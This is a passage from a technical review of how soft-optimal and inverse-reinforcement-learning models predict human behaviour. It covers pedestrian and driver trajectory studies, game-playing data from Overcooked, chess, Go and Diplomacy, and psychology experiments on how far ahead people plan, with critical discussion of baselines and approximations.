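Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, used people's walking paths to learn costs for features of their surroundings, so that a robot could reach its goal without getting in their way. Because the costs are tied to features rather than locations, the model can still make forecasts when the surroundings change or in a new location.

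Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012) did the same from video in *Activity Forecasting*. They used 92 clips of people walking up to a car, leaving a car or passing through, filmed in two outdoor scenes. A vision system applied nine labels to the scenes, including grass, pavement, kerb and car. Each state was a position on a grid, and its reward was a weighted sum of these labels, the distances to labelled objects and a constant for travel time. The researchers trained the model on 80 per cent of the clips and gave it the start and end of each test walk.

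| Model | Log loss per step (nats) |
|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.197 |
| Counts of past moves at each spot | 2.152 |
| One-step model using nearby features | 1.935 |
| Soft-optimal model | 1.594 |

The random walk assigns equal probability to each of nine moves. The count-based model is hardly better, because few people had crossed any given spot. The soft-optimal model assigns the actual step about 1.4 times the probability that the one-step model does. It also captures people's tendency to keep to the pavement even when cutting diagonally across the car park would be shorter.

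The one-step model's inputs covered only the features of neighbouring cells, not the walker's destination, so some of the gap must come from the destination alone. The gap therefore doesn't establish that walkers plan ahead. The study doesn't include an imitation baseline with the direction of the goal among its inputs, which would have separated the effect of planning from that of knowing the destination.

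Kitani and colleagues tested whether weights learned in one scene could predict paths in another, which is one of the few ways to expose a wrong reward. They measured the average distance between real and sampled paths, in pixels on the ground plane. In scene A, weights learned in scene B did slightly worse than weights learned in scene A (10.4 against 9.9). In scene B, the weights from scene A did better than those learned in scene B (7.5 against 9.0), which the researchers attributed to having more clips from scene A. The preferences therefore seem to carry over, but the comparison doesn't include a simple method, such as predicting a straight line to the destination, so it's hard to say how much of the accuracy in the new scene came from the learned preferences.

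### People who avoid each other

The video model treats the scene as fixed, but much of the skill in walking is avoiding other people. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, models everyone in an encounter at once. The probability of each combination of paths falls exponentially with a shared cost, which depends on travel time, squared speed, squared acceleration, and closeness to walls and other people. A separate part of the model covers discrete decisions, such as which side two people pass on and whether someone cuts through a group.

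One dataset came from four people in a room of about 11 by 8 metres. They read and memorised newspaper articles posted around the room, and at a signal all walked to their next article, so they kept getting in each other's way. An hour of this gave 81 encounters. The other dataset had 71 encounters from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. In five-fold cross-validation on both datasets, the model's predictions over the next four seconds were closer to the real paths than those of two standard methods: the social forces model, which treats walkers as particles that goals attract and obstacles repel, and reciprocal velocity obstacles, a rule for choosing speeds that avoid collisions. All the methods received each person's last recorded position as the target.

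Kretzschmar and colleagues also showed animations to ten people and asked whether each was a recording or a simulation. The participants thought 79 per cent of the real recordings were human, compared with 68 per cent of the model's paths and 35 per cent of those from the social forces model. This is a decent result for an objective function with so few terms, though a path that looks human may not be the one a particular person would take.

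The shared cost is a strong assumption. It amounts to a single planner choosing everyone's path for the common good, and Kretzschmar and colleagues accept that it would fail in an evacuation, where people compete. The model also drops the causal part of maximum causal entropy, because a probability over complete joint paths cannot represent a walker's uncertainty about which way the other person will step.

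### When the approximation is at fault

For continuous motion, the probability of a path x with total reward R(x) is

P(x) = exp( R(x) ) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp( R(x′) ) dx′

where the integral runs over every path the person could have taken. On a road map the soft Bellman equation supplies Z. With continuous positions, speeds and accelerations nobody can compute it exactly, so each study substitutes something simpler. A poor score may then be the fault of the substitute, and so may a good one.

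The crudest shortcut for matching feature averages replaces the model's averages with the values on its single most probable path. Kuderer and colleagues did this for pedestrians in 2012 and again in 2015 to learn individual driving styles from demonstrations. Real people deviate from the most probable path, and their average acceleration is higher than the path's. The fitting procedure can close this gap only by lowering the penalty on acceleration until the most probable path is as jerky as the average person's movement. The inferred reward therefore understates how much people care about comfort.

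Kretzschmar and colleagues replaced this approximation with thousands of sampled paths, drawn separately for each way of passing the obstacles and the other people. The judges took the new method's paths for human 68 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the older method using the same features. Most of that gap probably comes from the approximation, since both methods assume that a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost. The gap is nearly as large as the one between the new method and social forces, a different theory of walking.

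A more refined substitute is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the reward near the demonstrated path with a quadratic. If g is the gradient of the reward at that path, H its matrix of second derivatives and n the number of dimensions, the integral becomes that of a Gaussian and

log P(x) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (n/2) log 2π.

H has to be negative definite, so the first term is zero when the path is a local optimum and negative otherwise. The second term is larger when the peak is sharp, so that small deviations would have reduced the reward a lot. The method is fast and works if people stay close to one good path, but it leaves out every other peak. If a cyclist can pass a parked van equally well on either side, the true Z covers both sides, but the quadratic covers only the side the cyclist took. The computed probability is then twice what it should be, and the log loss is 0.69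 nats too low.

Sampling candidate paths avoids this problem, as long as the candidates cover the paths people take. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach, and a motorway study from the same year shows how it can go wrong.

### Motorway drivers and their own rewards

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses the NGSIM data, which give the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles on 640 metres of US Highway 101, ten times a second. The modelled driver chooses among about 30 trajectories for the next five seconds by the softmax rule. Each trajectory is a smooth curve to a final speed and a lane, with final speeds from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above it, in steps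 of 1. The reward depends on speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), closeness to the cars in front and behind, and how hard the manoeuvre makes other drivers brake. Collisions carry a large fixed penalty.

The researchers picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lane, and fitted each driver's reward separately. They also fitted one shared reward to 20 vehicles. They compared the resulting predictions with those from a constant-velocity forecast and a pair of hand-written rules, one for following the car in front and one for changing lane. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and real positions after five seconds.

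| Model | Average error | Guesses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward for each driver | 2.07 m | 3 |
| Shared reward | 2.68 m | 3 |
| Following and lane-change rules | 4.50 m | 1 |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m | 1 |

The table doesn't show that the reward models are twice as accurate, because Huang and colleagues scored them on the closest of their three most probable paths and each rival method on a single path (last column). In the same lane, candidate paths whose final speeds differ by 1 metre per second end up about 2.5 metres apart, so three guesses can cover a fair stretch of road. A constant-velocity forecast would also have scored better with two extra guesses, one slightly faster and one slightly slower.

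The comparison between individual and shared rewards is fairer, because both had three guesses. Individual rewards reduced the error by 0.61 metres, or 23 per cent. But the surrounding cars in this test mostly followed their recorded paths, so the model had near-perfect information about how the traffic would move. When the researchers used a forecast of the traffic instead, the error was 2.32 metres with individual rewards and 2.72 with shared rewards, a reduction of only 15 per cent.

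Even that may be too generous, because the training and test data must overlap. Huang and colleagues cut each vehicle's 50 to 70 seconds on the highway into 50 five-second segments, which total 250 seconds, then randomly assigned 35 to training and 15 to testing. Nearly every test segment must therefore share some seconds with a training segment from the same car. The shared reward benefited less from this overlap, because it was fitted to only seven or eight segments per car. A minute of driving also can't separate a person's preferences from the effects of the lane and traffic they happened to be in. Drivers surely do differ, and Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) consider most traditional inverse reinforcement learning unable to capture that diversity in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*. A cleaner test would fit a driver's reward to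 one day's driving and test it on another day's.

Huang and colleagues also found that an approximation can improve a model's fit to the training data while making its predictions worse. In the main version of their model, a car behind slows down if the modelled driver cuts in. In another version, the other cars kept to their recorded paths whatever the modelled driver did. With individual rewards, this second version fitted the training data better (a log-likelihood of −2.02 against −2.06) but predicted new segments worse (an error of 2.15 metres against 2.07). With a shared reward, the error rose from 2.68 metres in the main version to 3.17 in the second. The researchers' explanation is that if the other cars don't react, many of the imagined manoeuvres end in a crash or a near miss and drop out of the sum that approximates Z, which makes the real path look more probable than it should.

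Huang and colleagues also replaced each human path with a smooth curve between the same start and end conditions, because the recorded movements were too jerky to match the smooth candidates. This removed much of the information needed to test the softmax rule, leaving mainly a choice of final speed and lane. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) separates such tactical choices from operational behaviour, meaning how a driver carries out the manoeuvre and with what safety margins, and argues for checking both. In its case study, a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning, replicated from an earlier automated-car controller, didn't generalise to real traffic.

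One reason could be that the weights depend on the situation. Naumann and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned weights from three driving scenarios to compare the cost functions, and set out conditions that demonstrations have to meet before anyone infers costs from them. Such conditions are needed because a driver boxed in by slow lorries, for example, reveals nothing about how fast they would like to go. Misjudged gaps and a dislike of risk can also change how someone drives in some situations but not others, and laboratory tasks isolate these factors better than traffic records can.

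### Re-estimating the temperature as a person moves

All the models so far keep their parameters fixed during a forecast. That is dangerous for a robot, because a confident forecast may put the person exactly where they are not. Fisac, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, have the robot re-estimate the temperature from what the person has just done. The robot starts with a probability for each of several temperatures and updates it by Bayes' theorem after every step:

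P(τ | a₁ … aₜ) ∝ P(aₜ | sₜ, τ) P(τ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The forecast averages the predictions made at each temperature, weighted by these probabilities. While the person does what the reward predicts, low temperatures gain weight and the forecast stays narrow. When the person does something else, high temperatures gain weight, the forecast spreads out and the robot keeps further away.

For example, a robot might be predicting the steps of a walker who can go straight to a door, veer left or veer right, where veering is worse by one unit of value. The robot is 90 per cent sure that the walker's temperature is 1/3, which means nearly always going straight, and otherwise thinks it is 5, which means walking almost at random. At first it gives a left veer a probability of 0.07. The walker then veers left twice to get round a puddle that isn't on the robot's map. Each veer is about seven times as probable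 at the higher temperature, so the robot's belief in the lower one drops to 16 per cent, and its forecast for the next step becomes 0.46 straight, 0.27 left and 0.27 right.

This corrects the overconfidence within two steps, which may be enough for collision avoidance. But the forecast still gives right the same probability as left, although the walker has only gone left, and it still gives the highest probability to going straight into the puddle. If the walker keeps veering left, the loss settles at 1.17 nats a step, slightly worse than the 1.10 from guessing evenly among the three options. No temperature can do better than even guessing here, because the actions rank in the same order at every temperature.

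The estimated temperature also doesn't show why the forecast failed. It rises in the same way whether the walker avoided an unmapped puddle, had a different destination, was mistaken about which door was open or was careless. The reward doesn't change, so a robot using the model to help this walker would still infer that they were trying to go straight and doing it badly.

### Against learned predictors

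The studies of pedestrians and drivers above that report rival scores compare the reward-based model only with counts, a linear one-step model, hand-written rules and constant velocity, none of which is a strong imitation baseline. Most trajectory predictors for automated cars are now neural networks that predict several possible futures directly from recent movements and a road map. Huang and colleagues already wrote in 2020 that such methods performed strongly but were hard to interpret and generalised poorly.

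*Foresight in Motion* (Pei et al., 2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward over the scene around a vehicle, then rolls out a policy under that reward to find where the driver might be heading. A neural network turns these rough intentions into precise trajectories. The method is competitive with leading predictors on two large driving data sets, Argoverse and nuScenes, so an inferred reward can evidently help in guessing intentions. But the network can correct the soft-optimal policy's errors, so the method's accuracy does not directly measure how soft-optimal drivers are.

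## Games in which the score is known

The studies of drivers and pedestrians had to infer a reward. In a game, the rules fix the score, so if the players are trying to score, a poor fit is evidence against the model of behaviour rather than the reward.

Even when the score is known, players may care about other things, such as trying out a new opening or keeping out of a partner's way. Most games also have too many states to solve the soft Bellman equation exactly, so researchers approximate the long-run value of each action. Because these studies give the model the goal, they measure how well it predicts actions but can't show whether it would have inferred the goal.

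### Two cooks in a small kitchen

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses recordings of people playing Overcooked, a computer game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. At each step a player moves in one of four directions, uses whatever is in front of them or stays put. A game lasts about three minutes.

The researchers compared ways of predicting a player's next action in three kitchens. The soft-optimal model, which they call Boltzmann rationality, used the game's score as the reward. A second method used a near-optimal player that had learned by playing with copies of itself. The imitation baseline was a small neural network trained on other people's games. Neither the soft-optimal model nor the near-optimal player predicted better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The imitation baseline did far better than both.

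Laidlaw and Dragan's explanation is that people repeat their mistakes. For each kitchen, they show a player who returned to the same state several times in a game and took the same poor action each time. The soft-optimal model kept predicting a better action, because it treats each error as independent of the last. It fails for the same reason on the habitual commuter in the first section. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that biases, muscle memory or limited computation could make people consistent. Mistaken beliefs about the controls, which other researchers have studied in the game Lunar Lander, could also produce repeated errors.

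### Drawing a whole policy at once

Their alternative assumes that a person draws a whole policy at random and then sticks to it. Better policies are likelier, and the probability grows exponentially with the policy's expected return J(π):

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) exp( J(π) / τ )

P₀ is the weight a policy has before the score is taken into account. The researchers chose a P₀ that favours policies which nearly always take the same action in the same state. As the person plays, Bayes' theorem shifts probability towards policies that match the person's past actions, so after one error the model predicts the same error again in that state.

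The commuter example shows how much this can help. Suppose a policy is just a route to follow every day, J is minus the cost of one day's trip, and the temperature is 1. Before the first trip, this model and the soft-optimal model give the three routes the same probabilities, so both have a loss of 1.35 nats on the first day. After that, only one policy fits the observed route, so this model's loss is zero. Its average over thirty days is 0.045 nats a day, compared with 1.35 for the soft-optimal model.

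The version for Overcooked is less extreme, because its policies still include some randomness. Its J also covers the whole future, so a bad habit lowers a policy's probability each time it would recur. Laidlaw and Dragan accept that their model may predict very poor players badly.

Nobody can list all the policies for an Overcooked kitchen, so the researchers approximated the distribution in four steps:

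1. A neural network takes the state of the kitchen and a list of 1,000 random numbers. Each list makes it play as a different cook.
2. Training raises the cooks' average score while keeping them as varied as possible.
3. The researchers draw 50,000 cooks and record a game from each.
4. A second network learns from these games to predict the next action from everything that came before it.

The second network learned only from simulated cooks, but its log loss on real players was close to the imitation baseline's and much lower than the soft-optimal model's.

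The imitation baseline could have been stronger. It used only the current state, while the policy distribution could use the whole game so far. The researchers also stopped training it when it played best, not necessarily when it predicted best. Memory does seem to help imitation. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which studied people building given structures in Minecraft, found that an imitation model with memory predicted their actions better than one without. The paper notes that memory also lets a model infer what kind of player it is predicting, so the gain may not come from habit alone.

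### Temperature, time steps and standing still

Laidlaw and Dragan set the temperature at 0.1, the highest value at which simulated cooks still earned more than a negligible score, rather than fitting it to the players. A soft-optimal model approaches uniform guessing as the temperature rises, so a fitted temperature would have given a log loss no worse than that of uniform guessing, and possibly better.

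No temperature seems to make the model match both the players' actions and their score. At temperatures above 0.1, simulated cooks deliver almost no soup, while real cooks deliver plenty. At 0.1, the simulated cooks can score, but the model predicts single actions no better than chance.

The short time step is probably part of the reason. The recordings have around 1,200 steps in three minutes, or one every 0.15 seconds, which is faster than most people can react. A soft-optimal player earns an entropy bonus at every step. At a temperature of 0.1 and the study's discount factor of 0.99, a player who chooses uniformly among the six actions forever earns a bonus of 0.1 × log 6 / (1 − 0.99), or about 18 points, even without making any deliveries. If the game recorded actions twice as often, with the same discounting per second, the bonus would rise to about 36 points, although the players would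 be no different. The endless loops in the route models have a similar cause.

Short time steps also make one hesitation count as many errors. A player who pauses for a second makes about seven "stay" choices in a row. If each has a probability of 0.1 under the model, the whole pause has a probability of about one in ten million.

Such pauses, recorded as "stay", made up most of the actions, so a model can score well just by giving "stay" a high probability. If 60 per cent of actions were "stay", for example, a constant forecast that gave it a probability of 0.6 and split the rest equally among the other actions would have a loss of 1.32 nats, compared with 1.79 for uniform guessing.

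As a check, Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions from both the data and the forecasts. The soft-optimal model then did better, but still worse than imitation and the policy distribution. The policy distribution had a similar log loss to imitation but was slightly less accurate. Laidlaw and Dragan also tried a distribution over random policies that ignored the score. With all actions included, its log loss was close to imitation's, but without "stay" it predicted poorly. Knowing the score therefore helps to predict what people do when they act.

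Cooperation complicates the test further because the researchers used one policy for both cooks, so the modelled player expects their partner to behave the same way they do. Waiting for a slow partner to move may then look like an error, even though it is sensible.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people make independent errors several times a second, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they tend to choose better plans. The policy distribution, which applies the same exponential rule to whole ways of playing instead of single actions, predicted people well.

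Laidlaw and Dragan expected their model to infer rewards better too, but left testing this for future work. They argued that if the soft-optimal model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't infer the correct reward from behaviour. That seems too strong. The soft-optimal model predicts the commuter's route badly, but it could still infer that they are going to the office rather than the airport.

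### Habit as a starting point

Chess and Go allow larger tests, because websites and archives hold millions of games. The score is again known, but strong play is a poor description of how people play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested versions of KataGo, a leading Go program, on human moves. These versions matched the human move about 35 to 43 per cent of the time, while a network that imitated professionals matched 57.8 per cent of professional moves. KataGo plays to win and is not a fitted soft-optimal model, so this result is stronger evidence against near-perfect play than against the softmax rule.

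The researchers combined the two approaches. They began with a network trained to imitate human moves, which gives each action a habitual probability h(a|s). They then assumed that a player wants a high value but also wants to stay close to habit:

maximise E[ Q(s,a) ] − τ KL( π ‖ h )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's probabilities π are from the habitual ones. The solution is

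π(a|s) ∝ h(a|s) exp( Q(s,a) / τ )

If h is uniform, this is the softmax rule from the first section. This player starts from human habit, rather than from complete randomness as the ordinary soft-optimal player does, and departs from it when it has something to gain. For example, if habit favours a natural-looking move over a better one by 12 to 1, and the better move is worth two temperature units more, the odds are divided by about 7.4. The player then still favours the natural-looking move, but only by about 1.6 to 1. A soft-optimal player with no habits would favour the better move by about 7.4 to 1.

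For chess and Go, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations one at a time. It gives priority to moves that have worked well so far and to habitual moves it has rarely tried. An exploration constant sets the weight on habit. This search approximately solves a similar problem with the divergence measured in the opposite direction, so a move's probability is proportional to h / (c − Q), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Better moves still gain probability, but not exponentially. The chess results therefore support starting from habit more than they support the exact softmax formula.

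The values also came from human games, so Q estimates how a game between people would turn out from a given position, not the position's value under perfect or soft-optimal play. The table shows how often people played each model's top-ranked move, with searches of 50 steps.

| Players | Imitation alone | Best search setting | Search with least weight on habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
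| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small, but the standard errors are about 0.1 points or less, so the gains are real for all but perhaps the weakest players. Log loss also improves, falling from 1.440 to 1.418 nats for the chess players rated about 1900. Trusting the values too much makes the predictions worse than using no search.

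Search helps more when people have time to think. For the 1900-rated players, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in fifteen-minute games with fifteen extra seconds per move. The 2.2-point gain has a standard error of more than half a point, but the trend across game lengths is fairly consistent.

Adding search improves a model's play as well as its predictions. Networks that imitate strong players tend to play worse than those players. When search was set to best predict the 1900-rated players, the network with search scored 88 per cent against the network that only imitated. A model can therefore predict the usual move more than half the time and still miss the occasional decisions that win games.

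In Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which everyone moves at once, search improved the program's play but not its predictions of people's moves. The researchers used the version without negotiation and again penalised departures from habit. With a suitable penalty, search predicted people's orders as accurately as imitation did and scored about 1.4 times as much. Without a penalty, its predictions were much worse. If h is uniform, the method leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player is soft-optimal given that the others are too. This is the usual form of the soft-optimal model in game theory, and the comparison suggests that it lacks information about human conventions.

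*AssistanceZero*, which studied building in Minecraft, found a similar pattern. Models given the goal but no human data had a very high log loss and built much faster than people. Imitation models predicted people's actions far better. Adding search to imitation made the predictions slightly worse but brought building speed close to that of people. The model that best predicts single actions therefore isn't always the one that best reproduces people's overall performance.

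### Fitting how much people search

If players differ in how much they search, a single exploration constant may be the wrong thing to adjust. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead fitted a search budget, meaning the number of steps that the search runs before the player chooses. The budget can vary from move to move, so the model averages over it:

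P(a|s) = Σ_b P(b | group) π(a | s, b)

The group might be players with similar ratings. The calculation takes little compute because a search of 100 steps includes every shorter search.

The researchers trained an imitation network on about 6 million moves from the chess site Lichess. They then fitted the budgets on 50,000 further moves and tested them on 12,040.

| Model | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
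| Imitation, no search | 42.06% |
| Search with the same budget of 100 for everyone | 43.64% |
| Exploration constant fitted to each rating group | 43.77% |
| Search budget fitted to each rating group | 44.17% |

Adding search with a fixed budget achieves three quarters of the total gain over imitation. The fitted budget beats the fitted exploration constant by 0.40 points, or about 48 of the test moves. It also led when the researchers grouped the moves by the opponent's rating or by the length of the game, but these groupings used the same test moves, so they aren't independent confirmations.

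The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as we would expect if they measured planning. However, the model used the same imitation network for players of all strengths. Strong players choose better moves than the average player, and more search also shifts the predictions towards better moves, so a larger budget could reflect better intuition as well as longer calculation. It is harder to explain the rise with thinking time by better intuition. Experiments with simpler board games measure planning depth more directly.

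None of the chess comparisons include the ordinary soft-optimal model. The closest comparison on human data comes from a word game in the same paper. A speaker and a listener see three colours, the speaker describes one, and both win if the listener picks it. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person will interpret or choose words. The alternative model fixes the budget at one round and fits a temperature to the speaker's choice of words.

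With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time and the temperature model 83.9 per cent. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the temperature model was right 83.5 per cent of the time and the budget model 82.7 per cent. A model with no reasoning about the other person was right 83.3 per cent of the time. This evidence from people's words doesn't favour the budget model over the temperature model, although the fitted budgets suggested that the most successful pairs reasoned more about each other.

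Jacob, Gupta and Andreas found the most striking gap between the budget model and a softmax model in a simulation. Five artificial agents walked through mazes with five exits, looking 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44 per cent of their moves, while the softmax model, with a fitted temperature, predicted 20 per cent. The budget model also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, whereas the fitted temperatures were much the same for all five. But the researchers had generated the moves with the budget model's own rule, so the simulation shows how poorly a temperature can substitute for limited search but does not show how often people search in this way.

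The models also had to infer the value each agent placed on the exits, so the maze is a rare test of inferred goals as well as actions. The researchers reported how well they recovered the budgets, but not how close the inferred exit values were to the true ones. They attributed the budget model's remaining errors to those inferred values. If they are right, a model can describe planning correctly and still get part of the goal wrong.

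### Better predictors of chess moves

Imitation models have since become more accurate than earlier models that search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a network that predicts a move from the position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings. Without search, it predicted 57.1 per cent of moves in fast online games, while the best earlier model predicted 55.9 per cent with search and 55.7 without. The small gains from search in older studies may therefore have come partly from weaknesses in the imitation networks. A network can also learn the results of common calculations without carrying them out, so the greater accuracy of imitation models doesn't show that people aren't planning.

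Adding earlier positions to the input of a small version of Maia-3 raised its accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent. This is a problem for the soft-optimal model, because the best move in chess hardly ever depends on how the position arose. Some of the gain may come from castling, since the network otherwise sees where the pieces are but not whether a king may still castle, and earlier positions can help to settle that. But the gain was largest for weaker players, while missing information about the rules should affect predictions for everyone. Monroe and colleagues think that past moves mainly reveal what kind of player is moving. This fits the finding from Overcooked that past actions help to predict the next one.

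Search still helps to predict the strongest players' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) kept Maia-3 fixed and used a second network to adjust the probabilities of Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, based on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. The second network adds a number to the logarithm of each move's habitual probability, as Q/τ does in the formula above, but it learns the size of that number from human games.

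Carlson trained two versions on the same data, one with the engine's evaluations and one without, to isolate the effect of search. The evaluations lowered log loss by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000 and by 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. Without them, the extra network improved on Maia-3 by only about half a per cent. The benefit was greatest, at 41 per cent, where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it. That figure partly reflects how the positions were selected, because it covers only those in which the player's choice was consistent with the engine's evaluation.

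Cheating is a more serious concern, because any player who used an engine without being caught would make search look like a good model of human thought. Carlson removed chess programs and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, which together had supplied at least three quarters of the moves above a rating of 3000. Professional Go games are a safer test. Search lowered log loss by 1.8 per cent for professionals in 2014 and 2015, before programs could beat them, and by 2.2 per cent in 2025. It made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

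Carlson also tested how much it helps to know who is playing. Adding a list of 32 numbers for each player lowered log loss by a further 0.4 per cent for players rated above 2500, and by between 0.3 per cent for the strongest club players and 1.4 per cent for the weakest. These gains are small compared with the difference that consistency made in Overcooked. One reason could be that a cook returns to the same spot many times in three minutes, while most chess positions never recur, so repeated errors in chess have to show up as a general style. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which models individual amateurs, notes that the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. A model in which each person draws one fixed policy would therefore be wrong too, so it matters that Laidlaw and Dragan's policies leave some room for chance.

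## Experiments on how far ahead people plan

The search budgets that researchers inferred for chess players rise with skill, but better intuition could produce the same rise. Psychologists avoid this problem by using small puzzles in which they know every payoff and can work out how many steps ahead a player has to look. A soft-optimal person takes the whole remaining task into account, and these puzzles show fairly directly that people often don't. It is less clear how much this matters for inferring what people want.

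### Losses that stop the search

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 people to move among six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and every move brought a fixed gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss. The players first practised the layout until they could reach a given box in nine tries out of ten. At the start of each round, the screen showed how many moves they had to make, from two to eight, and the aim was to earn as much as possible in total. An eight-move round has 256 possible sequences.

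The large loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. In the 140-pence group, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided it. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through the large loss to reach a 140-pence gain.

The simplest model assumed that players looked ahead to the end of the round and expected to make no errors on the way. This is the softmax over optimal values from the first section, not the full soft-optimal model. The other models let the player stop early:

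Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1 − p) max Q(s′,a′)

p is the probability that the player stops thinking at that point and treats the rest of the round as worth nothing. One model used the same p everywhere, while the pruning model used one value after a large loss and another after any other move.

In 77 per cent of choices, the full look-ahead model gave the higher value to the move the person made, whereas guessing would be right half the time. The best model, which included pruning, reached 91 per cent. Both figures come from the choices used to fit the models, but a comparison that penalised extra parameters also favoured pruning. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping the look-ahead was higher after a large loss.

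People seemed to prune about as much when it cost them money as when it didn't. Huys and colleagues conclude that large losses make people stop searching by reflex. But with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

Pruning can look like a strong dislike of losses. Suppose one move loses 100 pence and the next gains 140. The pair is worth 40 pence to a player who considers both moves. If the player stops planning after the loss with probability p, the pair's average value is −100 + 140(1 − p), which is negative once p exceeds about 0.29. A player who never looks past the loss values the pair at −100. A model that assumes full look-ahead can reproduce that value only by valuing the loss at −240, which greatly overstates how much the player dislikes losing money.

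Huys and colleagues tested this explanation by giving every gain and loss its own subjective size. The resulting model did poorly with full look-ahead. In the model with pruning added, people appeared to weigh the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gain, but the evidence for pruning remained.

A limited horizon doesn't explain every mistake in this task. One move cost 20 pence but led to a box from which the next move could gain 140. With two or more moves left, people sensibly made it 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they still made it about 40 per cent of the time, although the other button would have gained them 20 pence. Nobody needs to look ahead on the last move, so this looks more like habit. The best model reproduced it by making boxes attractive if they had paid well in the past.

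### What replaces the missing steps

A person who stops looking ahead needn't treat the rest as worthless. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, studied a scheme that simulates the next h steps and then adds a habitual value for the state it reaches:

Q = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{h−1} + V_habit(s_h)

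In a task with three stages of choice, a weighted mix of strategies with different planning depths fitted people's behaviour better than any single depth, and people planned less deeply under time pressure. Time pressure is a useful manipulation because it can be applied without changing the payoffs. A full-horizon model, which assumes that people plan to the end of the task, would have to explain the hurried choices with a different reward or temperature, even though the person wants the same things.

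Habitual values also make a short horizon hard to detect. Someone with accurate values for familiar places can choose well while looking only a step or two ahead. On a well-known commute, they might choose the same routes as a full planner until roadworks made the old values wrong. Huys and colleagues tried a similar substitute for the part of the search that players skipped, but it didn't improve their model, so people may not use habitual values this way in every task.

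If planning takes time, the best depth depends on the situation. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) derives a rule for when to stop planning from a trade-off between speed and accuracy. On this view, a model that gives each person one fixed horizon would be wrong even if that horizon matched the person's average planning depth.

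Games show how planning depth changes with practice. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, too many for anyone to search. In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a model that scores positions with a rough rule, explores the most promising lines of play first and stops at a random point. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) builds on their model and gives an average of 636 search steps per move for people with hours of practice, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead.

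Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* that planning depth in such games increases with expertise up to a ceiling. They put the ceiling near classic estimates for top chess players, who looked ahead 3.6 to 5.4 moves on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most, but they also cite a study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8 moves.

These depths depend on the rule that scores positions. If the rule is cruder than the players' own judgement, the model may need extra search to explain their good moves. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) describes the four-in-a-row model as informative but open to refinement. It uses neural networks to estimate how well any model could predict the moves, which helps show what the planning model is missing.

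### Do people match their depth to the problem?

Eluchans and colleagues tested whether people plan only as far as a problem requires. Players traced a path through a grid on a phone to collect coloured gems without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds per puzzle and could backtrack. The analysis covers 65 people who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

The researchers compared these people with eight planners. A planner of depth 3, for example, finds the shortest path that collects three gems, follows it and then plans again. Going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others. The researchers defined a puzzle's required depth as the depth of the shallowest planner that could solve it. They ran each planner 500 times per puzzle and compared the number of gems it collected with the number people collected before they first backtracked.

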